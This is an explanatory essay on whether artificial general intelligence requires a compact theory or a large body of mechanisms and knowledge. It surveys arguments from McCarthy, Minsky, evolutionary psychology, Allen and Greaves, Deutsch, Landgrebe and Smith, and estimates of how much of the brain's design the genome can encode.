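# Will artificial general intelligence need one simple theory or a complex body of knowledge?

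## What the question asks, and what could be simple or complex

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental tasks people can, from holding a conversation to learning a new trade. Researchers have disagreed for decades about what building one would take. Some think a few general principles, or a short program built on them, are enough (the compact-theory view). Others think AGI needs many distinct mechanisms, a large stock of specific knowledge, or both (the many-parts view).

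The word "roughly" in that definition obscures how hard intelligence is to define. Legg and Hutter (2007) wrote that "nobody really knows what intelligence is" in *Universal Intelligence*, which tries to define it mathematically for any machine. They point out that feats of memory and calculation once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence but are trivial for computers. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2007) offered a looser working definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. He described the field's long-run aim as programs that do this as well as humans, which is close enough to AGI for present purposes. The dispute depends less on the exact definition than on what is supposed to be simple.

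### Four things that can be simple or complex

Four things could be simple or complex. The first is the theory, a set of ideas that explains how intelligence works, as Newton's law of gravitation explains the orbits of planets. The second is the learning program, the code that people write to turn data or experience into a trained model. The third is the trained model itself, a fixed structure filled with learned numbers called parameters. The fourth is the knowledge the system holds, such as the capital of Peru or how to calm a frightened dog.

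Chess shows how much these can differ in complexity. The rules fit on a page, but the record of chess play, with its millions of games and its manuals on openings and endgames, fills libraries. Nobody could work out that record from the rules, because the rules don't determine which games people played. The nearest thing in chess to a learning program is a coach's advice on how to improve (play a lot, go over your losses, change what went wrong). That advice also fits on a page, but what a grandmaster learns by following it for ten years would not.

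A short theory can still require a long program. The equations of fluid flow fit on a few lines, but the weather-forecasting programs built on them run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Engineers can also write a short program that works without having a theory of why it works. A trained model and its knowledge differ too, because part of what a system learns may be a method rather than a fact. A pupil who memorises the product of every pair of two-digit numbers will give the same answers as one who learns long multiplication.

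People who call intelligence simple and people who call it complex may both be right, if the first group means the learning program and the second means what a mature mind contains.

### Description length

The complexity of some of these things can be expressed as a number. An object's description length, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure independently in the 1960s.

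The Python command print("0"*1000000) prints a string of a million zeros and is 18 characters long, or 144 bits at eight bits a character. A record of a million coin flips, with 0 for tails and 1 for heads, is a string of the same length, but almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits will print it, and the best anyone can do is copy the string into the program. There are 2^1,000,000 possible strings of flips but fewer than 2^999,980 programs that save more than 20 bits, and each program prints only one string. So fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

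Description length has three properties that matter for the argument over AGI. Something that looks random can have a short description, as with the first million digits of pi, which look as patternless as coin flips but can be computed by a short program. The choice of programming language changes the result by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator from one language to the other. Nobody can compute description length in general, and McCarthy notes that proving a program is the shortest one, or even close to it, is an unsolvable problem. A working program therefore gives only an upper bound, and the shortest program may be much shorter.

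Anyone with a learning program, its training data and the random numbers used in training can rerun the training and get the same model. The model's description length therefore cannot be much greater than that of these three together. If a short program produces a model with an enormous description length, nearly all of the extra length must have come from the data or the random numbers.

The measure doesn't include how long a program runs, how hard it was to find, or whether anyone can understand it. A program of a few hundred bits might take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

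### Einsteins, tricks and crib sheets

McCarthy gave the compact-theory view its most quoted line when he joked that human-level AI might require "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and ...", in the wording given by Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*. Michael Faraday did the experiments on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later turned into equations, and the Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. McCarthy's serious point was that conceptual breakthroughs would come before large-scale engineering. Guillén Torres dates the remark to 1978 in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*. The exact numbers are unreliable, since Markoff's (2011) obituary in the *New York Times* gives 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of the Manhattan Project's resources.

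McCarthy's plainer statements point the same way. In a set of lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) asked whether human-level AI would come from computers a thousand times faster, more entries in Cyc (a hand-built collection of common-sense facts), or bigger neural networks. McCarthy's answer was no. Fundamental new ideas were most likely necessary, so the wait might be five years or five hundred. Three years later, McCarthy suggested that the computers of the 1970s had already been fast enough, had anyone known how to program them. The field has since built much bigger neural networks, so later events test that part of the answer most directly.

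Still, McCarthy only partly supports the case for simplicity. McCarthy said that intelligence involves many mechanisms, some understood and some not, and is not a single thing. The 2004 slides also list many things a human-level system must know, including how objects feel and smell, and what other agents like and fear. McCarthy seems to think that a handful of great scientists could find the missing theory, but that the system would also need a large body of knowledge.

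Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at MIT with McCarthy, took the opposite emphasis. His book *The Society of Mind* describes a mind as many processes, each simple and different from the rest. In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick." The power comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". He argues that every method a person has is imperfect, but a person who gets stuck can try another method for the same goal, look at the problem from another viewpoint, or fall back on a habit from an earlier stage of life. A mind built on one principle would have no alternative when that principle failed.

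Minsky's examples of diversity, though, include both built-in and acquired features. The machinery inherited from fish and reptiles is part of the brain's built-in design, and only this kind of diversity counts directly against a short learning program. During their lives, people also learn many ways to reach each goal and take on a heritage of language and culture, which a short learning program, if one existed, would be expected to produce.

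The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby attribute much more of the diversity to what is built in. They helped to found evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a set of adaptations to the lives of ancestral hunter-gatherers. In *Evolutionary Psychology* (1993), they observe that people own both screwdrivers and saws because each does one job better than the other, and that the body has a heart and a liver for the same reason. Similarly, a woman who used her circuits for choosing food to choose a mate might choose badly. They conclude that the brain is a collection of mini-computers, each dedicated to one problem, with further circuits to combine their output. Writers often call this the "Swiss army knife" picture of the mind.

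The analogies rest on an argument about learning. General rules of inference, such as the rules of logic or Bayes's rule for updating probabilities, apply to every subject because they contain no information about any particular one. According to Cosmides and Tooby, a system with only such rules is soon overwhelmed by the number of possible hypotheses. Evolved problem-solvers come with "crib sheets", built-in expectations about their subject. Babies less than ten minutes old turn their eyes and heads towards face-like patterns, but not towards scrambled versions of them. At two and a half months, infants show surprise when one solid object seems to pass through another. Cosmides and Tooby argue that a child could learn very little without such expectations.

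This is the most serious case for the many-parts view among the classic statements, and it has a direct consequence for AI. *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, a later chapter by the same two authors, separates dedicated intelligence, the ability to solve a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, the ability to solve new ones. It grants that humans have both, but rejects the idea that improvisational intelligence is easy to understand in concept and might soon be built into machines. It suggests that this ability might have arisen when evolution bundled more and more specialised programs together, inside an architecture that tracks where each piece of temporary information applies.

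How much of this applies to machines depends on where crib sheets can come from. Humans inherit theirs through genes shaped by evolution, and a child has only a few years of experience to add to them. A computer can take in far more data than any child, so a general learner might develop its own. The screwdriver analogy also fits computers imperfectly, since a single ordinary computer can do accounts, play music and steer aircraft. Salamon and colleagues count this as modest evidence for simplicity, but it concerns only the hardware. The programs for those jobs differ as much as saws and screwdrivers do.

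Some researchers argue from the brain's complexity that intelligence needs many parts. Michael Nielsen, in an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, replies that variety on the surface has often turned out to have a simple source. Planets, comets and tides seemed unrelated in the sixteenth century, and Newton later explained them all with one law. Nielsen accepts that intelligence might still need a large number of distinct mechanisms. He doubts that anyone will find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements AI, but recommends searching as if one existed, and quotes the mathematician Jack Schwartz's guess that some of the hoped-for developments "may lie one hundred Nobel prizes away". McCarthy's list comes to fewer than nine physicists. A hundred great ideas would be many more than that, but they would still fit in a textbook and be far fewer than the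 millions of facts a well-stocked mind might hold, so the answer could lie well between one simple theory and a vast body of knowledge.

### What depends on the answer

Salamon and colleagues named the disagreement the "intelligibility of intelligence". Intelligence is highly intelligible if efficient methods for it follow from simple general principles, as in physics, and unintelligible if those methods can only be a collection of special-case solutions. The three authors, two of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed that many disagreements about the future of AI are partly about how intelligible intelligence is.

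They argue that the more intelligible intelligence is, the more one should expect human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, and so with little warning. People can see special-case fixes accumulate one task at a time, but they can't tell how close anyone is to finding a missing idea. If progress comes through neuroscience, high intelligibility means that researchers will understand why the brain works, and build machines on its principles, before they can copy a whole brain in software.

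They also forecast that if intelligence is intelligible, superhuman AI systems should have a large advantage over people in designing still better AI, and growth past the human level may be sudden. The paper does not explain why, but a plausible reason is that greater intelligence speeds up progress more when progress depends on insight than when it depends on thousands of separate fixes that must each be tested.

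If intelligence is intelligible, people may also be able to understand a design well enough to show in advance that it is safe, even far above the human level. If it is unintelligible, the forecast is gradual development that relies on black-box technology and tricks copied from the brain, and produces systems too complicated to prove safe or control in advance. High intelligibility would therefore give people less warning but a better chance of understanding what they are building.

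Salamon and colleagues found that the evidence favoured intelligibility only "weakly", and called it extremely preliminary. A learning algorithm that in the long run predicts as well as any computable one fits in 100 lines of Python, but it needs infinite computing power, so it is weak evidence about efficient methods. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, which suggests that evolution could make animals cleverer by adding more of the same. They reason that this should fail if intelligence were a list of unrelated tricks, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book yields the numbers in the second half. But a bigger brain might also hold bigger versions of many specialised circuits, so the correlation does not settle much. Complex learning also evolved separately in lineages as distant as octopuses and their relatives,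 parrots and primates, so it may be fairly easy to invent.

Other evidence supported both views. Human communities became more capable through general inventions like the scientific method and particular ones like potato farming. AI research had advanced sometimes through general tools for reasoning with probabilities and sometimes through special tricks, which the paper says include Google's method for ranking web pages.

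A single scale of intelligibility works best if the theory and the program are both simple or both complex, but with machine learning one can be simple and the other complex. McCarthy recognized in 2004 that programmers who reached human-level AI by writing down knowledge in logic would have to understand what they had built, while a learning or evolutionary system might get there "without the understanding". In that case, one forecast could be right and another wrong. A short learning program could bring AGI suddenly and still produce a trained model that nobody can read, and the hope of a demonstrably safe design depends on reading it.

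## The argument from human complexity, in three versions

Many people who doubt that AGI could be simple, or could arrive soon, argue from human complexity. They point out that human intelligence is enormously complicated and that nobody has a theory of it, and they conclude that a machine with the same abilities must be complicated too, or a long way off. Versions of the argument range from the mild claim that AGI is some decades away to the bold claim that it will never be built.

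### The complexity brake

The mild version comes from Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay for *MIT Technology Review*. Paul Allen had co-founded Microsoft and later set up an institute for brain research, and Mark Greaves is a computer scientist. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to leave human intelligence far behind by about 2045, an event that Kurzweil and others call the singularity. Their argument runs roughly like this:

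1. Human-level AI needs much better software, and faster computers alone won't supply it.
2. To write that software, people first need a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.
3. The deeper scientists go into a system as intricate as the brain, the harder further understanding becomes.

Conclusion: human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

Hardly anyone disputes the need for software. McCarthy, who suspected that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, would have agreed.

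Allen and Greaves called the slowdown in understanding the "complexity brake". As researchers learn more about a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge to describe it and keep extending their theories. Their main example is the brain. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, whereas evolution and environment have refined each circuit in a brain individually, so closer study keeps turning up more variation. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling quoted this passage with approval and thought the same was true of cancer, of other diseases with genetic and environmental causes, and of macroeconomics.

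The brake probably does slow the task that Allen and Greaves described, which was to understand the brain thoroughly "at a micro level". It is less clear whether it slows the search for principles of cognition. A reader of Kling's post objected that the world had looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it, and another reader answered that Newton had uncovered complexity nobody knew was there. They were talking about different kinds of knowledge. Astronomers have learned an immense amount about the Solar System since Newton, but nobody needs most of it to predict an eclipse. If the software for AGI depends on a few principles, the detail of real neurons may not be an obstacle to finding them.

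Allen and Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's trend of accelerating progress was not a law of physics and would hold only until it stopped. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) replied that technology is like a gas, which behaves very predictably as a whole even though nobody can predict the path of one particle. Nobody can predict how a single project will turn out, he argued, but the overall trend is steady. He added that when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, researchers moved on to the next kind of component.

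The comparison with a gas makes the trend look more predictable than it is. A gas is predictable because it contains a vast number of particles that move almost independently, while research projects are far fewer and researchers copy one another. Kurzweil made a stronger argument when he replied that the genome is far too small to specify every circuit separately, so the circuits cannot all be unique.

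AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, an analysis by a group that studies forecasts about AI, points out that the forecast of slow progress rests on qualitative claims, which can't settle a date. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, without some measure of both, nobody can tell whether researchers will get there by 2045.

The whole argument depends on the remaining premise, that understanding must come before software. AI Impacts lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone could duplicate a brain without understanding it in detail. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, by Ayesha and Parag Khanna, quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone because the programmer must also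 know how everything works together. Lincoln Cannon disagreed within days of their essay, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand.

Allen and Greaves have the better case on duplication. A scan that records which neurons connect to which leaves out how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with use, so someone has to supply those rules from knowledge of how neurons behave. But their own example suggests that building an equivalent can be much easier, since birds remain much harder to understand than aeroplanes are to build. The Wright brothers tested a couple of hundred small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel rather than simulating a bird. They kept the shapes that gave the best lift and flew in 1903, years before engineers had a satisfactory theory of lift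 for a real wing.

Kurzweil could have pressed this objection harder. He denied that he wanted to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it, and said that people did need to learn how types of neurons work and how the brain's modules connect, so that AI researchers could borrow the methods. He added, almost in passing, that much of AI had advanced "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". That remark weakens Allen and Greaves's argument more than the comparison with a gas does. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that quotes both essays at length, judges Allen the more realistic of the two because neuroscientists understand the brain poorly and AI researchers understand it far worse. But that ignorance matters only if AI research depends on knowledge of the brain.

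### One of the best ideas ever

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, also thinks that understanding must come first, but has a very different idea of what people need to understand. In 2012 Deutsch published an essay called *Creative Blocks*, which the Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford also put online. It describes the field of AGI as having made "no progress whatever" in six decades. (A reader objected in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that researchers had made an important advance with probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another.)

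Deutsch is nonetheless certain that AGI is possible. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process in as much detail as anyone likes. Brains are physical objects, so some program can do what they do. The argument for why nobody has written it goes as follows:

1. What sets human thinkers apart is the ability to create new explanations.
2. Programmers can't write a program for an ability that nobody can specify.
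3. Nobody can specify this ability, because no theory explains how brains create explanations.

Conclusion: AGI has to wait for such a theory, and research that isn't aimed at finding one will fail.

Deutsch supports this by comparing two programming jobs. A programmer who has to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit can use a formula, or a table that gives the right output for every input. If the job is to produce a new explanation of dark matter, good enough for a physics journal, no such table can exist, because any explanation in it would already be known. Deutsch concludes that the missing theory belongs to philosophy. With it, people could identify which programs can create explanations before running them. Deutsch compares attempting AGI without this theory to building ever taller skyscrapers in the hope that they will learn to fly.

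None of this implies that the theory is long. Deutsch believes that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He ends the essay by granting that a single idea may be all that is missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had. The argument from DNA has a gap, because a small genetic difference could complete a very large body of machinery that both species share. But it is consistent to believe that there is no theory of intelligence yet, that AGI is impossible without one, and that the theory will fit on a few pages.

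The lack of a theory today doesn't show that no simple theory is possible. People had wondered for more than two thousand years why living things fit their surroundings so well. In 1850 they still had no good theory, and anyone could have argued that life was too varied for a simple one. In 1858 Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the theory of natural selection, which can be stated without mathematics. The biologist Thomas Huxley is said to have reacted with "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!"

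The lack of a theory of intelligence is still some evidence against a simple one. Capable people have looked since the 1950s, and if a short theory were easy to find, somebody would probably have found it. Their failure lowers the odds of a theory that is easy to find much more than the odds of a short one.

The weakest step in Deutsch's argument is the claim that programmers must be able to specify an ability before they can give it to a machine. Nobody has written down rules that reliably distinguish cats from dogs in photographs. Programmers solved the problem by writing programs that learn the difference from labelled pictures, so they had to specify only how to learn. Deutsch would reply that explaining dark matter differs from recognising cats, because people reach explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by generalising from examples. That may be how science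 works, but it doesn't show that a learning program can't develop the ability to guess and criticise on its own, as it does the ability to recognise cats.

### Systems that nobody can model

The boldest version takes up a whole book. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, and Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company. The book first came out in 2022, and the second edition keeps its core argument. Reviewers have treated it with respect. Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, thought it perhaps the strongest argument anyone had made against AGI, and Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, called the book "formidable". In outline:

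1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and the rest of the central nervous system.
2. Nobody can model a system of this kind mathematically in a way that lets it run on a computer.
3. A machine could equal human intelligence only by running such a model.

Conclusion: AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, for systems with a particular list of properties. A complex system's parts, and even the kinds of parts it has, change over time. How two parts affect each other depends on which parts they are, and several forces act at once. A constant flow of energy keeps the system from settling down. Its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and very small differences in its state can grow into large ones (mathematicians call this chaos). The weather, an ecosystem and a brain have most or all of these properties. An engine has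 few of them, and engineers can write equations that predict its behaviour well.

Another item on the list, non-ergodicity, matters most for machine learning. A system is ergodic if watching it for long enough reveals how it behaves in general. A die is ergodic because ten thousand throws show how often each face comes up, and the next ten thousand can be expected to give similar results. According to Landgrebe and Smith, complex systems are not ergodic. A person's next ten years may be nothing like the last ten, and a conversation can take a course that no earlier conversation took. A learning program finds regularities in a sample and can rely on them only if later cases resemble that sample. If the system keeps changing, no sample is representative, however large it is.

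This is a better argument than simply appealing to the brain's complexity, because it gives a reason why more data might not help. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, wrote a long reply to the book, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques. In his view, they haven't shown that it is logically impossible or ruled out kinds of theory not yet in use.

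In University at Buffalo's press release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics of greater significance than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." This comes close to conceding that the barriers, though very high, don't make AGI impossible, since new mathematics could remove them.

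The same distinction explains why Landgrebe and Smith flatly disagree with Deutsch. Deutsch's principle that a computer can imitate any physical process guarantees that a suitable program exists. It doesn't provide a way to find the program, or to measure a living brain precisely enough to set it running. Landgrebe and Smith's arguments are about those two tasks. Both sides could therefore be right, but then "for mathematical reasons impossible" overstates what the book establishes.

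Rapaport also objects that even if nobody can have a perfect theory of the brain, perfection may be unnecessary and even unhelpful. This challenges the premise that a machine must run a model of the brain. An AGI has to do the kinds of things a brain does, but it doesn't have to copy one, just as an aeroplane doesn't have to copy a bird.

The weather, which Landgrebe and Smith count as a complex system, can be simulated realistically far beyond the point where it can be predicted. Forecasts of the rain in a particular town lose nearly all their value after about two weeks, because small errors in the starting measurements grow. Yet climate scientists run closely related programs for simulated centuries, and the storms and dry spells they produce look like real ones. Similarly, it may well be impossible to predict what a particular person will say at dinner next month. That would be a serious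 problem for copying that person into software, but building a machine that can converse well at dinner doesn't require the prediction.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a model trained on old conversations can't hold its own at dinner, because the next conversation will be different. The first edition of their book, published some months before ChatGPT, had a chapter on why machines will not master human language. In the second edition, they apply the argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and conclude that it holds for them too. In its description of the book, the publisher still asks why people's dealings with AI, such as a bank's telephone system, remain so unsatisfactory after more than fifty years.

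This is hard to refute as a claim about perfect mastery, since any mistake a chatbot makes will support it, but it has done badly as a forecast of what machines could do with language. Language models now talk for hours on almost any subject and cope with sentences nobody has written before. A non-ergodic system can still contain many lasting regularities. New conversations differ from old ones, but they evidently share enough grammar, facts, and ways of arguing and joking for a large sample of old ones to be very useful.

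In a conversation reproduced in *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence* (Kinsella, 2025), Smith also made a more specific prediction, that it would be impossible to create a machine that beats people at poker when the players can see one another. This prediction is testable, but a machine can win at poker without reading faces, which is Rapaport's point about function again. Two-player poker has a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In 2017 the program Libratus played an approximation of it and beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands without seeing their faces. Adding a camera would not have put Libratus at a disadvantage, because it could have ignored the picture and its opponents would still have had no face to read. With more players the mathematical guarantee disappears, though a related program beat professionals at six-player tables two years later. Smith may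 still be right that reading faces is hard for machines.

### From one complex example to every possible one

All three versions infer that because human brains are intelligent and complex, anything as intelligent must also be complex, or at least can't be built until someone masters the brain's complexity. But one example shows only that such complexity is sufficient for intelligence, not that it is necessary.

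Arithmetic illustrates the gap. A person who multiplies two four-digit numbers uses a brain of some 86 billion neurons and often gets the answer wrong. The Intel 4004, a chip designed in 1970 for a desktop calculator, had about 2,300 transistors. If only brains had been able to multiply, somebody might have concluded that multiplication needs billions of parts. Multiplication is one narrow task with a known method, though, while intelligence covers an enormous range of tasks, and perhaps nothing simple can cover that range. The brain's intricacy can't show this, so the claim needs an argument about the range of tasks.

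The description length of a working brain, like that of a working program, is only an upper bound on the complexity an intelligent system needs, and such a system may be much simpler. There are good reasons to think the bound is loose. The brain also has to regulate breathing and body temperature, grow from a single cell, and run on about 20 watts. Evolution tends to build on old parts and rarely starts again with a clean design. No one knows how much of the brain's complexity is needed for intelligence alone.

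Still, if the only known example of something is complex, people should be somewhat more inclined to expect the next one to be complex too. A careful defender of the argument could settle for this weaker claim, which would support a forecast about AGI with wide uncertainty, but not a claim about what AGI must be or can never be.

Evolution is also the clearest counterexample to the premise that a theory has to come first. It produced human intelligence by variation and selection, with no understanding of cognition at any stage. Copying that process may not be practical, because evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of animals, and nobody knows how much computing it would take to match that.

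Evolution's success on Earth also doesn't show that success was likely. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so they would find that it had evolved on theirs even if such planets were extremely rare. These doubts are about how many resources evolution needed and how lucky it was. Evolution still produced intelligence without a prior theory, and that one case is enough to refute the claim that intelligence requires one.

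### Planets, elements and species

Michael Nielsen answers the argument by saying that variety on the surface often has a simple source. His *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* supports this with Newton's law of gravitation and with other examples that fit the case of intelligence better.

Chemists in the 1860s knew about sixty elements, with properties as different as those of gold and chlorine, and many more compounds. In 1869 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table in which similar properties recur at regular intervals, and left gaps for undiscovered elements. Within seventeen years, chemists had found three of them (gallium, scandium and germanium), and their properties were close to those Mendeleev had predicted. In the twentieth century, quantum mechanics explained the pattern with a few rules about how electrons arrange themselves around a nucleus. Nielsen's other example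 is the diversity of life, which arose through natural selection.

Nielsen uses these cases only to show that apparent complexity doesn't rule out a simple explanation, and a few examples are enough for that. They can't show that a simple explanation is likely, because Nielsen chose subjects where one was found. At least as many subjects have stayed complicated, including Allen and Greaves's example of cancer. In the 1970s many researchers hoped to find a single cause and perhaps a single cure, but researchers have since divided cancer into hundreds of diseases with different mutations and treatments.

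Biology is also harder than physics, which makes the planets a doubtful comparison. In the Solar System, one body is much heavier than all the rest, the others are far apart, and a single force accounts for nearly all of the motion. Few living things are that simple. The astronomer Martin Rees, in a contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), observes that experts can discuss galaxies and subatomic particles with confidence, while their advice on diet and child care changes from year to year. He considers the problems of complexity that hold biologists back "more daunting than those of the very big and the very small". In Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, he estimates that about 99 per cent of scientists work on subjects where complexity is the obstacle and a deeper theory of particles would not help.

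But Rees allows that such subjects may contain simple ideas. In the same essay, he calls new concepts particularly crucial for understanding really complicated things, such as migrating birds and human brains. Those concepts would have to be at the right level. Quantum mechanics, for example, governs every atom in a bird but doesn't help explain how the bird finds Africa.

Natural selection is a concept of that kind, and the most instructive of Nielsen's cases because both sides can use it as evidence. The theory can be stated in a paragraph, and it explains why there are so many species and why each fits its way of life, but it doesn't describe the anatomy of any of them. Anyone who wants to know how a bat's ear works has to study bats, and zoologists have published a vast amount of such detail. So a simple process can produce complex things, and someone who understands the process perfectly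 may still understand very little about its products. If intelligence resembles this case, the compact-theory view could be right about how minds come about, and the many-parts view could be right about what is in them.

Whether biology is a fair comparison therefore depends on what people want explained. The human brain is an evolved organ, and the history of biology suggests that a theory of it will be full of special cases. Building AGI means engineering a function, and the record of finding simple theories looks better for functions. The principles of flight, for example, are much simpler than birds. Nielsen mostly leaves this point aside because the appendix treats an algorithm for intelligence as one that thinks along essentially the same lines as a human brain. A footnote allows that other forms of intelligence might exist, but they deserve more attention because the dispute is about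 building machines.

### A theorem without a theory

Allen, Greaves and Deutsch all made the testable prediction that software with the highest human abilities would have to wait for a scientific or philosophical account of how people think. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question in pure mathematics that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

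When a globe spins, its axis stays in place. Mathematicians call a line, plane or larger space that an operation carries into itself an invariant subspace. The problem was whether every operation of a certain well-behaved type (a bounded linear operator) on a certain infinite-dimensional space (a separable complex Hilbert space) has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space, counting only subspaces that include their own limit points. The paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none.

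No accepted theory explains how mathematicians think up counterexamples. Developers make models like Claude by running a learning program on a vast amount of human writing, using a great deal of computing power. This is very hard to reconcile with the claim that programmers must understand an ability before a machine can have it. Allen and Greaves's conclusion about 2045 could still come true, but the premise behind it is now much weaker.

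A defender could reply that research mathematics is only one ability, and that AGI needs roughly all of them. This is true, and the proof alone doesn't show that AGI exists. But the defender would still have to explain why some other ability should require a prior theory when research mathematics, which people have long regarded as one of the highest abilities, did not.

The result also depended on existing human knowledge. Models like Claude learn from text that includes the work of generations of mathematicians, which is partly why the models' developers can do without a theory of mathematical thought. So the proof weakens the link between AGI and understanding, but it doesn't support the idea that AGI could do without a large stock of knowledge.

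Deutsch's 2012 essay proposed that a program able to produce a new, publishable explanation of dark matter would presumably be an AGI. The task seemed impossible to specify because nobody could list the acceptable outputs in advance, and the same is true of finding a counterexample to a famous conjecture. But a computer can check a proof line by line, which is not possible when judging whether an explanation of dark matter is a good one. A sympathetic reader of Deutsch can therefore hold that machines have learned to search for proofs but not yet to explain.

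Deutsch gave a different reason for doubt in a later reply to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had proposed a test for a future model. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes Deutsch as saying that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", and that nobody can test for AGI the way one tests software. By this standard, the proof is little evidence of general intelligence, because mathematicians had posed the problem long before. But the standard also makes it much harder to test whether AGI needs a theory, because if no output could count as evidence that a machine is generally intelligent, no output could show that a theory wasn't needed to build it.

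This result challenges Landgrebe and Smith's view least, because they expect machines to fail in certain kinds of changing system, and mathematics has fixed rules. Conversation is a much better test of their view, and machines have done far better at it than the first edition led readers to expect.

People still don't understand intelligence, and that starting point is all that remains of the argument from human complexity. The success of trained models has changed this less than one might think. Allen and Greaves warned that people could have a complete diagram of a bird and still not know how its parts work together in flight. Engineers who train a language model can read the exact value of every parameter, which gives them a more complete diagram than any anatomist has had, but they still can't explain most of what the model does. Deutsch wanted a theory that would let people work out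 which programs have an ability before running them. Developers still have to run a new model to find out what it can do and what it will do wrong.

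## How much of the brain's design fits in the genome

Kurzweil's best reply to Allen and Greaves was that the genome is far too small to specify every circuit in the brain separately. Simple arithmetic supports him. The genome, the full set of DNA a person inherits, is a chain of about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome comes to about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Everyone has two copies, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds little. Those 750 megabytes have to cover the liver, the skeleton and the immune system as well as the brain.

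### From DNA letters to brain connections

Michael Nielsen took the sum further in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* by trying to isolate the DNA that makes humans cleverer than chimpanzees:

1. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 125 million base pairs.
2. At two bits each, the difference comes to 250 million bits.
3. Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain, so Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits.
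4. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. A coarse description, with ten numbers for each connection, would take about 70 quadrillion bits.

The wiring thus takes about half a billion times as many bits to describe as the genetic difference. English prose carries roughly one bit per letter, so the 125 million bits of genetic difference are equivalent to 25 million words, or thirty King James Bibles. A group of people could divide that up and understand it between them, but they could not do this with the wiring.

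The ratio of half a billion makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it compares the wiring of a whole brain with only the DNA that differs from a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's argument from DNA has the same gap. Nielsen admits the gap, but guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in that differing DNA. But in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If he is right, the wiring should be compared with the whole genome, which lowers the ratio to about 12 million.

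*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) more cautiously estimates that a record of the connections in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, might take at least a quadrillion bits. That is still more than 150,000 times what the human genome can hold. By contrast, the genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* could in principle list every connection in the worm's nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of which neuron connects to which takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million.

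### Redoing the sum with complete ape genomes

Nielsen's 125 million matches the total of two early estimates given in *What makes us human*: 35 million places where a single letter differs, and about 90 million letters that one species has and the other lacks. Those estimates came from incomplete genomes, which mostly left out long repetitive stretches of DNA because geneticists had trouble reading them.

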